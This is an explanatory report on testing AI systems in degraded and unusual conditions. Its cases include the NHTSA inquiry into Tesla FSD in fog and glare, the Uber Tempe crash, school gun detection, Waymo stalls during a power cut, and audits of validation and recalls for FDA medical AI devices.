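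Adding up evidence from week to week improves the trade-off between false alarms and slow detection. The hospital could keep a running total, adding the amount by which each week's figure exceeds 19%, subtracting any shortfall, and never letting the total drop below zero. If it raises an alarm when the total passes 10 percentage points, it will get a false alarm about once every 18 years and detect a rise to 20% after about ten weeks on average. Engineers call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart. It suits small, lasting changes, but a sudden failure, such as the loss of a laboratory feed, needs a separate check that works within minutes.

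Pan and colleagues recommend choosing a method according to how much harm false alarms and delays would do. A ten-week delay may do little harm if the model flags patients for a routine dietary review, but a hospital should accept more false alarms to find out sooner that a sepsis alert has started to miss cases.

Changes in reporting rules can look like drift too. In June 2025 the US government raised the damage threshold for reporting crashes of automated vehicles. Anyone who plots the raw number of reports across that date could mistake the effect of the new rule for an improvement in safety.

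### Gaps in the records

People and companies avoid using systems in conditions where they don't trust them. Waymo's cities get hardly any snow, so its 271 million miles contain almost no evidence about driving in snow. Users can create similar gaps. If drivers turn off a pedestrian warning in heavy rain because it keeps giving false alarms, its failures in rain disappear from the records and its measured performance improves.

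Records also omit failures that nobody notices. The 2026 sepsis study counted patients as having sepsis only if they eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so it recorded patients missed by both the model and the staff as not having sepsis. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and ten of them never receive treatment because both the model and the staff missed it. If the model flags 54 of the other 90, its recorded sensitivity is 60%, but its true sensitivity is 54%. Failing to verify unflagged cases also inflates sensitivity.

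Records also make it hard to separate the possible causes of poor performance. The second Epic model did worst at the two sites, Michigan and Oregon, where all the data came from a large referral hospital. Their patients had more complex illnesses and developed sepsis more often, typically later in their stay. Any of these differences could explain the lower accuracy, and four health systems are too few to show which ones do. To find the cause, a hospital would have to examine individual missed cases and reconstruct what data the model had when it calculated each score.

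## Investigated failures in use

After a serious failure, investigators try to reconstruct what data the system had, what it did with them, and what the people involved could have known. A good reconstruction proves that a failure is possible and can show the steps that led to it, but it can't show how often it happens.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises and must be ready to take over. It relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. In October 2024 the US road regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into how FSD performs in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which the car killed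 a pedestrian.

By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine such crashes. It upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The inquiry now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million.

In 2024 NHTSA asked whether FSD reacts properly to poor visibility. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) focuses more narrowly on whether FSD detects that its cameras have a degraded view and warns the driver in time. Tesla introduced software for this purpose, called the "degradation detection system", when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021.

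In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

At 100 km/h, a driver who needs three seconds to look up and react travels 83 metres before braking, then about 55 more while braking hard. If fog keeps the cameras from detecting a stopped vehicle until it is 80 metres away, even an instantaneous alert comes too late for the driver. The car has to warn the driver about the fog itself, before any obstacle appears.

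Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash in late June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. A slightly earlier alert would count as an effect but would not necessarily have prevented a crash. Tesla also began the update after at least one of these crashes, so judging the update by them favours it. NHTSA's concern extends to the updated software, and in March it planned to analyse six more recent incidents. The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

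There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

Calculating a crash rate for fog, glare and dust from the nine crashes requires knowing how many miles FSD drove in those conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by weather.

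Tesla's published safety statistics are also in dispute. Senator Markey's office (2026) released a letter to NHTSA that cites a Reuters investigation and calls the statistics misleading and incomplete. Even a sound overall crash rate would not show how reliably the system works in fog.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla to measure

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, contains 24 numbered requests. Several of them together amount to an outline for testing FSD across its range of operating conditions.

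In one request, NHTSA asks Tesla for the greatest distance at which each sensor can detect an object, the greatest distance at which it can classify one, and how accurately it measures relative speed. Tesla must give each figure for clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke, and glare. For conditions that vary in severity, NHTSA also asks for the physical level, such as the visibility range or the density of the fog. If Tesla has no such figures, it must supply comparable test data or explain how much it expects performance to fall and why.

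Another request covers timing:

| Interval | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| From an obscured view to the system recognising it | FSD is driving on poor images and the driver has had no warning |
| From recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage | A slow decision uses up time the driver may need |
| From first detection to an alert | The driver can't respond to a problem that only the software has registered |
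| From the alert to disengagement | If this is too short, the driver gets control before being ready |

Suppose FSD takes four seconds to recognise fog, alerts the driver one second later and disengages two seconds after that. A driver who needs three seconds after the alert to take over would get control one second too early. At 100 km/h, the car would have travelled nearly 200 metres between the fog first obscuring its view and FSD disengaging. Each step might look reasonable by itself, so a tester needs to time the whole sequence.

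NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. A developer can answer this only by testing conditions it did not design the detector for.

Tesla must report the true and false positives, true and false negatives, and threshold in use for two versions of the detection software. It must also state how many of its training and test examples contain fog, glare or dust. These numbers would show whether Tesla had tested the conditions in which the cars crashed. But the request doesn't require Tesla to split the error counts by condition, so a good result in glare could hide a poor one in fog.

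Another gap in the inquiry is that its definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions the car can counter. NHTSA gives ordinary rain and darkness as examples, since the car has wipers and headlights. In the track tests described earlier, pedestrian braking did worst in darkness.

Several of NHTSA's requests concern the driver. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked for any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to notice and respond. The change may make false alerts less annoying, but a driver looking away from the screen could miss a real one.

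NHTSA also lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is consistent with what FSD can do. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". He was replying to a post with a video in which FSD was said to struggle in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Drivers who believe such statements have little reason to watch more closely in fog.

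### The dispute over radar

Tesla's main argument for using cameras alone is that a second kind of sensor can make a car less safe. Musk, quoted by Futurism, claims that if radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) disagrees with the cameras, the ambiguity about which sensor the car should rely on increases risk. In messages published in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk wrote that Tesla's cameras had become so good that ordinary radar added more noise than useful information. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek's reporter disagreed and pointed to existing products.

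The argument about ambiguity has some merit, since a car that trusts its radar will brake for nothing if the radar mistakes a metal sign for a stopped lorry. But the car could give more weight to cameras in clear air and to radar in fog, which affects radar much less than cameras. Disagreement between the sensors is also useful, because it suggests that one of them has gone wrong. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, makes a similar point in Carscoops, describing radar as a way to check error-prone computer vision.

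Tesla's cameras have some redundancy. Tesla's recall notice *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* argues that a car can still change lanes safely with one pillar camera blocked, because other cameras cover overlapping areas. This overlap is a reasonable defence against mud on one lens but a poor one against fog, which degrades every camera at once. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* identifies this lack of redundancy as the reason Tesla's camera-only approach is controversial. Some Tesla engineers also objected to removing radar, but Musk overruled them, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*.

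If radar mostly added noise, removing it should have reduced false braking, but complaints increased. Carscoops reports 34 complaints of "phantom braking" in the 22 months before Tesla removed radar, and 107 in a later three-month period. By May 2022, NHTSA (2022) had received 758 reports of unexpected braking in 2021 and 2022 models. These counts don't support Musk's claim, but they are weak evidence about radar, because Tesla was selling more cars, its software was changing, and publicity encourages people to complain.

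On 2 July 2026, NHTSA closed its inquiry into unexpected braking, a case about false positives. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) says the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. NHTSA's request about visibility, dated the same day, continued a separate case about false negatives. The two cases may be connected. In the request, NHTSA asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether those changes led to more misses.

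Earlier outside tests could not have shown whether FSD notices fog. Krisher (2021) reported for the Associated Press that Consumer Reports and IIHS were withdrawing their top safety endorsements from cars built without radar. By February 2022, IIHS had tested the camera-only cars and was satisfied, according to *After Model 3, Y Tesla Removes Radar From Model S, X* (Nedelea, 2022). But IIHS's standard tests measure crash prevention features on a dry track in clear weather.

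Most of the documents that might settle the matter are not public, including an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras in poor visibility, and has asked for the emails and test records behind it. Electrek expects the document to show that radar catches hazards that cameras miss, but admits that it doesn't know the contents, so its expectation rests on little more than the title.

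The inquiry was still open in August 2026, when Tesla's answers were due. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and false braking. The August deadline still applied to the questions about detection distance and timing. Tesla may ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential, as it did for an entire earlier response (NHTSA, *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises a similar concern about redacted federal crash records.

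### Uber's test car in Tempe

Investigators know far more about a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car, driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's own records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

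| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Changed the classification again and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path; a one-second hold on braking began |
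| 0.2 | The hold ended, an alert sounded and the car began to slow gradually |

The sensors worked. When radar first detected Herzberg, the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) and was more than 100 metres away. Hard braking could have stopped it in about 30 metres. But each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so it never classified her as a pedestrian.

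Uber's engineers added the one-second hold because they worried that the software would detect emergencies that didn't exist and make the car brake or swerve violently. The hold gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. Afterward, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

This rule did not account for the speed of an unavoidable collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). A simple stopping-distance calculation suggests that braking hard from 1.2 seconds before impact would have roughly halved that speed. The designers had accepted a delay in every real emergency to reduce false alarms, and relied on the operator to make up for it.

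The operator was watching a video on a phone and looked up about a second before impact. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking active. The car avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

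Uber's road testing had given little warning of this failure. In the previous 18 months, its cars had 37 crashes while driving themselves, and in 33 of those another vehicle hit the Uber car. Testers learn little from such driving about how a car handles pedestrians who cross mid-block at night. They could have staged this on a closed track with a dummy and a bicycle, but would also have needed to measure how quickly a bored operator responds.

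People still disagree about who was responsible. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber's self-driving group had no formal safety plan. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. As Tesla did with its update, Uber evaluated its revised software on the crash that prompted the revision. It told investigators that the new version would have begun braking four seconds before impact.

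### School gun detection in Nashville and Baltimore County

Two failures in American schools in 2025 involved the same software, sold by Omnilert, but opposite errors. The software searches images from a school's security cameras for visible guns and sends possible detections to people for review.

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student in the cafeteria, injured a second, and then killed himself. Omnilert's gun-detection software raised no alert. A school district spokesman said the attacker was too far from the cameras for an accurate reading. The company's chief executive said the software had not failed to recognise the gun, because the gun was not visible to the cameras.

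Those two explanations imply different remedies. If the gun was in view but too small in the image, a sharper camera or a better model might have detected it. If it was out of view, only a camera placed elsewhere could have helped. They also produce different sensitivity figures. A company that counts only guns its cameras could see would leave Antioch out, while a school that wants to know how many armed attackers the system would catch should count it as a false negative. Parents would probably assume they were being given the second figure.

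On 20 October 2025, the software flagged a 16-year-old student who was holding a crumpled bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Armed police arrived, then handcuffed and searched him.

The district's security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert expressed regret but said the process had worked as intended, because the software is meant to pass possible threats to a person for a decision. The superintendent defended the software on similar grounds. The student's family and local politicians objected that a child had been held at gunpoint over a snack.

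Both accounts can be true because they define the system differently. A test of the software with its reviewers would have counted this case as a success, since the reviewers corrected the error, while a test of the whole response would have counted it as a dangerous failure. To find the fault in advance, the district could have run a drill in which reviewers cancelled an alert, then checked whether everyone who received the alert also learned of the cancellation.

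The two cases can't show whether the alert threshold was too high or too low. Guns are rare enough in schools that most alerts will be false. In a district with 7,000 cameras, even one false alarm per camera every ten years would mean about two a day. A false alarm does far more harm if people send armed officers than if someone looks at the picture and dismisses it.

Choosing a threshold would require staged tests with replica guns at different distances and angles, partly hidden and in poor light. The tests would also need to include phones, umbrellas and other things students carry. The public explanations of the two failures included no results from such tests.

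### Waymo's stalled cars in a San Francisco power cut

A system can also fail when each unit is doing roughly what its designers intended. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and stayed there, blocking traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

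Waymo's cars already treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to proceed, the company explained in a post three days after the power cut. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the cut, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks when its fleet was smaller, and said it was now revising them.

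Such a backlog can appear suddenly. Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. Hardly any car waits when 600 requests arrive an hour, but at 1,500 the queue grows by 300 every hour, and after two hours a car that asks for help will wait half an hour. Stalled cars may also block other Waymo cars, which then ask for help.

Stopping to ask a person for help works for one car at a dark traffic signal, but it fails when a power cut makes hundreds of cars need the same few people at once. Testing one car at one signal would not reveal this problem, however often the test was repeated, because each request for help would occur on its own.

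It is still hard to judge how badly the fleet performed. Waymo's post gave the number of signals its cars crossed but not how many cars stalled or for how long, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. Crash statistics don't help because they leave out cars that block an intersection without hitting anything. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that such fleets can cope with an earthquake, when blocked streets could delay fire engines and ambulances.

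Waymo proposed notifying its cars of power cuts under way so that they could cross dark signals with fewer requests for help. This would shorten the queue of requests, but each car would then make more decisions without help at intersections where human drivers are also improvising. A test of the change would have to simulate the whole fleet with every signal dark at once, the actual number of remote staff on duty and a slow phone network, since a power cut can also disrupt phone service.

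## Why this testing is often left until late

Developers often wait until late in a project to run the kinds of test that might have exposed Uber's and Waymo's problems, or never run them. Few researchers have counted how often this happens, so most of the evidence comes from audits of what developers had tested by the time they released or described a system.

### How common it is

Medicine is the best-documented field. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes information on the AI-enabled medical devices it authorizes. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) checked the public record for all 903 devices on the FDA's list by August 2024. For 505 devices (56%), they found mention of a clinical performance study. For 218 (24%), they found a statement that no such study had been done, and for 180 (20%),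 they found no information either way.

Even where a study existed, the public record gave few details. Sensitivity was reported for only 36% of the 505 devices and specificity for 35%. Fewer than 30% had results by sex, and fewer than 25% by age. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, an audit of 691 devices on the list by 2023, found similar gaps, with some study details for 53%. Where the record gave a sample size, the median was 300. A study of that size would include about 30 people from a group that makes up a tenth of patients, and perhaps only a handful of them would have the disease.

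These audits may overstate or understate the lack of testing. A company may have run a study and kept it private, so the share of devices without any study could be lower than the record suggests. But a clinical study at one hospital with good scanners does not test robustness, so the share of devices never tested under varied conditions could be much higher. The most reliable figure is the 24% of devices with an explicit statement that no study took place.

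Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, applied a much stricter standard by looking for trials that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Of the devices authorized by December 2025, they could link 34 to a registered trial, and only three to a trial that measured such outcomes. They relied on links in FDA documents, so they would have missed any trial not linked there. A device can also be robust to blurred images even if no trial has shown that it saves lives.

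Outside medicine, Liu, Lin and colleagues reviewed AI that helps decide which machine does which job and when (*Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, 2025, updated to August 2026). In the 101 studies they classified in detail, they found four AI-assisted systems in routine use and five pilots or testbeds. They chose the studies for relevance, so these counts don't show how common field testing is in general.

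In the scheduling studies, Liu and colleagues found plenty of evidence on whether schedules were workable and efficient, but less on whether a system could tell that conditions had moved beyond those tested, or on retesting after a change. One research team designed a fallback for contradictory predictions, but no test case triggered it. At the computer maker Lenovo, planners could correct the AI's schedules, but the published account doesn't include how many corrections they made or whether they made them in time.

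Some researchers openly postpone the evaluation. In *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026) designed a system in which AI drafts database queries for analysts who look for intruders in a company's network, and a separate program checks each query before it runs. The paper sets out five stages of evaluation: tests on prepared data, replays of past incidents, staged attacks, a supervised pilot and limited real use. It gives pass marks for the first stage, such as blocking every unsafe request that testers plant, but leaves evidence of the system's effectiveness in real use to later work.

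De La Cruz and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that demonstrations of AI can create premature confidence. Publishing a design before testing it is reasonable because other people can then criticise it, but a company may adopt the design and skip the evaluation.

### Data and labels that do not exist yet

Developers can't test a system on records of its use until people have used it. In 2021 Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues published interviews with 53 people who built AI for high-stakes purposes, such as health care and farming, in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. 92% of them had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data caused trouble later.

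A little over half of the interviewees had trouble when a system built on clean data was used in the physical world, with its dust, shadows and shifting cameras. Such problems could take two or three years to appear, and almost always appeared after release. The interviewees worked in difficult settings and were recalling their own projects, so 92% isn't a failure rate for AI projects in general. But their accounts suggest that some systems don't get a real test in degraded conditions until they are released.

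Labels can take even longer to obtain than data. Someone has to decide whether a foggy image contains a pedestrian, or wait several days to learn whether a patient had sepsis. Developers therefore tend to test on labelled data they already have. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a review of published research, reports that most validation of medical AI uses data similar to the training data.

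### An envelope that nobody has fixed

Testers also need to know which conditions the system must handle and how well. In 2023 Khan Mohammad Habibullah and colleagues reported interviews with 19 people at five companies, all working on the software that cars use to perceive their surroundings. The interviewees had difficulty specifying requirements in advance, and relied heavily on driving scenarios and descriptions of the conditions a car is designed to operate in. They struggled to define rare cases, to put numbers on quality, and to detect when a car was leaving those conditions.

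The interviews suggest how these difficulties could delay testing, though they cover only nineteen people from one industry and can't show how widespread the difficulties are. For example, if nobody has decided how far away a car must detect a pedestrian in fog, a tester can measure the detection distance but has no basis for calling the result a failure. A busy team may then see little point in the test.

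Testing can also be delayed when it is unclear which company is responsible for it. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) notes that nobody can validate a system (check that it suits its intended use) without knowing what that use is. The company that builds a model often doesn't know how customers will use it, while customers know their own needs but not how the model works. Each may expect the other to test the system under unusual conditions.

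### Expensive simulators and rare failures

Simulators let a team test dangerous conditions early, but someone has to build the simulated world first. In 2021 Afsoon Afzal and colleagues published a survey of 82 robotics developers about testing in simulation. They identified ten kinds of difficulty, including differences between the simulator and reality, constructing scenarios, the computing and staff time required, and results that changed from one run to the next. A small team may find it easier to test the real robot outdoors in dry weather.

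The European review reports that clinical validation in medicine is slow and expensive because it needs planning, data collection and expertise. When failures are rare, the return on this effort is uncertain. A team could spend months building a simulator, run a thousand trials without a failure, and still be unable to support the failure rate it wants to claim. The same money might visibly improve average accuracy.

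### Results that expire

For a 2022 paper, Shreya Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who maintained machine-learning systems in fields such as chatbots, self-driving cars and finance. The engineers retrained their models at intervals ranging from an hour to several months, so a six-week test would often be out of date before it ended.

These engineers still tried to catch bad changes early, released new versions to a small share of users first, and added recent failures to their test data. Frequent changes made slow tests impractical and automated tests more valuable.

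An AI agent with a memory can also behave differently from one week to the next, even if its developer changes nothing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and describes this problem. It recommends setting conditions under which test results expire and making a named person or body responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

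### Rewards for average accuracy

About a third of Sambasivan's interviewees described problems caused by conflicting rewards. Building models brought publications and prestige, while careful work on data brought little recognition. Collecting and labelling images of dirty lenses is data work, so it probably brings little recognition too.

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) compares how researchers evaluate models with what users need to know. It identifies six assumptions that would have to hold for the differences not to matter. In the crudest case, a developer who makes these assumptions relies on one accuracy figure, measured on test data that resemble the training data. A single figure makes it easy to rank models for publication, but a hospital with an old scanner can't tell from it how well a model will work on its images.

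Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that sales create a similar incentive. Investors value medical start-ups largely by whether they have FDA clearance, and insurers may pay for cleared devices even if no one has shown that they help patients. A long trial costs money, delays income and could produce an unwelcome result. The argument is plausible, but Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't survey companies about why they had skipped trials.

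The interviews and surveys have a similar limitation. They are good evidence that developers face these difficulties, but weak evidence of how much each one delays testing. People may also find it easier to blame missing data than to admit that nobody thought to test a particular condition, such as rain. A study that followed teams from the start of a project and recorded when they first tested each condition would give stronger evidence of what delays testing.

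### The case for waiting

A developer can also have a good reason to wait, because prototypes change and a claimed failure rate has to apply to the version that people will use. Suppose a team builds ten versions of a pedestrian warning and runs 300 track trials on each, enough to support a claimed failure rate of less than 1% if none fail. Of the 3,000 trials, 2,700 would have tested versions that the team discarded. The team could have spent that money on testing the final version more thoroughly.

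Early results can also mislead a team into poor design decisions. A prototype may do badly in fog because of a faulty camera that the team was about to replace, or do well because its alert threshold is so low that no driver would tolerate the false alarms.

This argument holds for estimating a failure rate, which should be based on tests of the final configuration or something very close to it. It is a much weaker reason to put off looking for faults. A team can find out that a camera can't detect a dark coat on an unlit road without knowing a precise failure rate, and that finding will probably apply to every later version with the same camera. Waiting also doesn't work for systems that never reach a final configuration, such as agents that accumulate memories or models that engineers retrain every week.

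### What early design fixes

By the time a team has a final version to test, some of the possible remedies have become very expensive:

| Early choice | What a late test might reveal | Why the remedy is difficult by then |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The cameras can't detect a stopped car in thick fog | Cars on the road lack the wiring and space for another sensor |
| Logging | Nobody can tell how old the data were when an alert failed | No one can recreate records that the system never kept |
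| Alert threshold | False alarms double in poor conditions | Staffing and procedures assume the original number of alerts |
| Fallback | Drivers need four seconds to take over but get two | The car needs earlier detection or another safe way to stop |

Sensors are the clearest case, since a software update can't add radar to a Tesla built without it. A threshold is only a number in the software, but it affects how many staff are needed to check alerts. The hypothetical alert system in the section on false positives produced 670 alerts per 10,000 cases in clear conditions and 1,120 in degraded ones. If each alert takes three minutes to check, a hospital that planned for about 34 hours of work per 10,000 cases would need 56 in degraded conditions. A manager has more options for handling the extra work if testing reveals it before staff are hired.

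In 2016 Tim Menzies and colleagues examined 171 software projects and found no consistent sign that problems took more effort to resolve if they had gone unnoticed for longer. This weakens the case for the general rule, often repeated by engineers, that a fault costs far more to fix the later they find it. But the study measured only the effort of fixing software, not the cost of replacing a sensor in a million cars or the harm done before anyone noticed the fault.

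### Recalls of medical AI

Recalls give some idea of what developers miss before release. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, which made 182 recalls in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109. (A recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, and needn't remove the device from use.)

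Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance. Lee, Kramer and colleagues report that this is about double the rate for all devices cleared the same way. That comparison may exaggerate the difference, because many AI devices were new, and a device that has been on the market for only 18 months can only have been recalled early.

Another calculation adjusts for how long each device had been on sale. It gives a 3.4% chance of a recall in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that. The yearly rate roughly halved after the first year and again after the third, which suggests that many of the faults were already there at release.

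Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.7. For example, if manufacturers recalled 4% of validated devices, they would recall about 10% of the others. The estimate adjusts for the device's medical specialty, when the FDA cleared it, and whether the manufacturer was publicly traded.

This doesn't show that skipping validation caused the recalls, because the two groups of devices may differ in ways the calculation left out, such as whether the product includes hardware. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied the 903 devices from Windecker's audit and found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of those that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. A scanner has more parts that can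 fail than a program does, regardless of how its maker tested it.

Ren and colleagues' own results show how much such differences could matter:

| Clinical performance study | Devices recalled | Estimated chance of recall within a year, for a typical device |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2.6% | 3.7% (interval 1.2% to 12.7%) |
| None | 7.8% | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| No information | 7.2% | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

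Before adjustment for other characteristics, manufacturers recalled devices without a study three times as often as devices with one. After adjustment, the estimated chance of recall was only about a third higher, and the intervals overlap almost completely. For devices with no information about a study, the recall rate was 1.39 times that of devices with one, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect or a large one.

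The adjusted figures may also understate the effect. Ren and colleagues adjusted for problems reported after a device went on sale. If poor testing led to those problems, and they led to a recall, this adjustment would hide part of the harm from poor testing. Their statistical method also pulls weak effects towards zero, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance for a pattern.

Together, the two studies give reason to suspect that missing validation raises the risk of a recall, but they don't establish this or show that a test in varied conditions would have found the faults. A researcher could read the recall notices and judge which faults a simple test would have exposed. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them. Such problems may arise when a device enters a setting unlike the one its developers had in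 mind, so testing with a few users in a different hospital might have revealed some of them.

### Cheap tests before the design is final

A few runs in each important condition are enough to look for serious weaknesses, though they will usually miss rare ones. If a prototype fails in 40% of runs in some condition, five runs have a 92% chance of producing at least one failure.

A team can often start with recordings, blurring images, delaying a data feed or deleting every tenth reading without involving a real road or patient. Suppose it has 2,000 recorded cases with known answers and runs three versions of each, one original, one blurred and one delayed. That makes 6,000 runs, which take ten minutes of computing at a tenth of a second each. The team still has to repeat the tests when the model changes, but that takes only another ten minutes. It should also hold some cases back for a later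 check.

Some tests don't need a working model. A person in a driving simulator can respond to a mock alert before anyone has built the detector, which gives an early estimate of how much warning drivers need. De La Cruz and colleagues propose beginning with invented data and stand-ins for the real databases, so a team can check that the broker blocks unsafe queries before it handles private records. They also suggest removing one safeguard at a time, after predicting what will go wrong. If nothing goes wrong, either the safeguard is unnecessary or the test is too easy.

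Planning and record-keeping take even less work. A team can list the conditions the system is meant to handle in a table, mark those for which it has no data, and start collecting that data first. It can decide what counts as a failure before it sees any results. It can also have the system log when each input arrived, how old it was, which version of the model was running, and what the person did after an alert. Without those records, later investigators may be unable to tell whether a failure came from an outdated input or a bad prediction.

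Early tests like these can help a team decide which design to abandon, but they can't show that the finished system is ready for use. A blurred recording won't show how a driver reacts to rain on the windscreen, and people will probably respond faster to a mock alert in a quiet laboratory than to a real one late at night.

### What guidance and law require, and when

US rules for medical devices leave much of this testing to the developer. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lee, Kramer and colleagues note that this route doesn't require a prospective test on people.

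The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report for the US Air Force, describes testing at several stages. During development, testers measure performance on data kept out of training. Later, operational tests can reveal how the environment degrades performance. Heavy rain and fog, for example, can distort a sensor's input. After these tests, the developers may need to retrain the model on new data.

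A team that followed this order too literally would first test its system in fog after it had chosen the sensors. But the chapter also calls for tests that imitate an adversary at every phase of a system's life, including development and retraining. It recommends simulating an attack that makes the AI fail, to check whether the system's monitor detects the failure. A team could do this as soon as it had a working monitor.

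NIST's August 2026 draft framework, TEVV-Athlon, is more flexible. Public comment on it closed on 6 October. Its method has four stages. According to Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, an organization sets out its objectives, designs the evaluation, carries out the measurements, and then questions what the results mean. The draft recommends real-world testing alongside benchmarks, and warns that a measure can stop being useful once people aim for a high score on it.

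Organizations can apply the framework as needed, so it doesn't require anyone to test earlier. Following its order could still help, because a team can set out what it needs to learn before it has a model to test. Monitoring after release would be a poor substitute for earlier testing. NIST (2026) describes it as necessary, but says its best practices and validated methods are still at an early stage.

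Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them for an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. These systems include many medical devices and programs that screen job applicants. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including ones in their surroundings, and backup plans are one way to achieve this. Developers must also state accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

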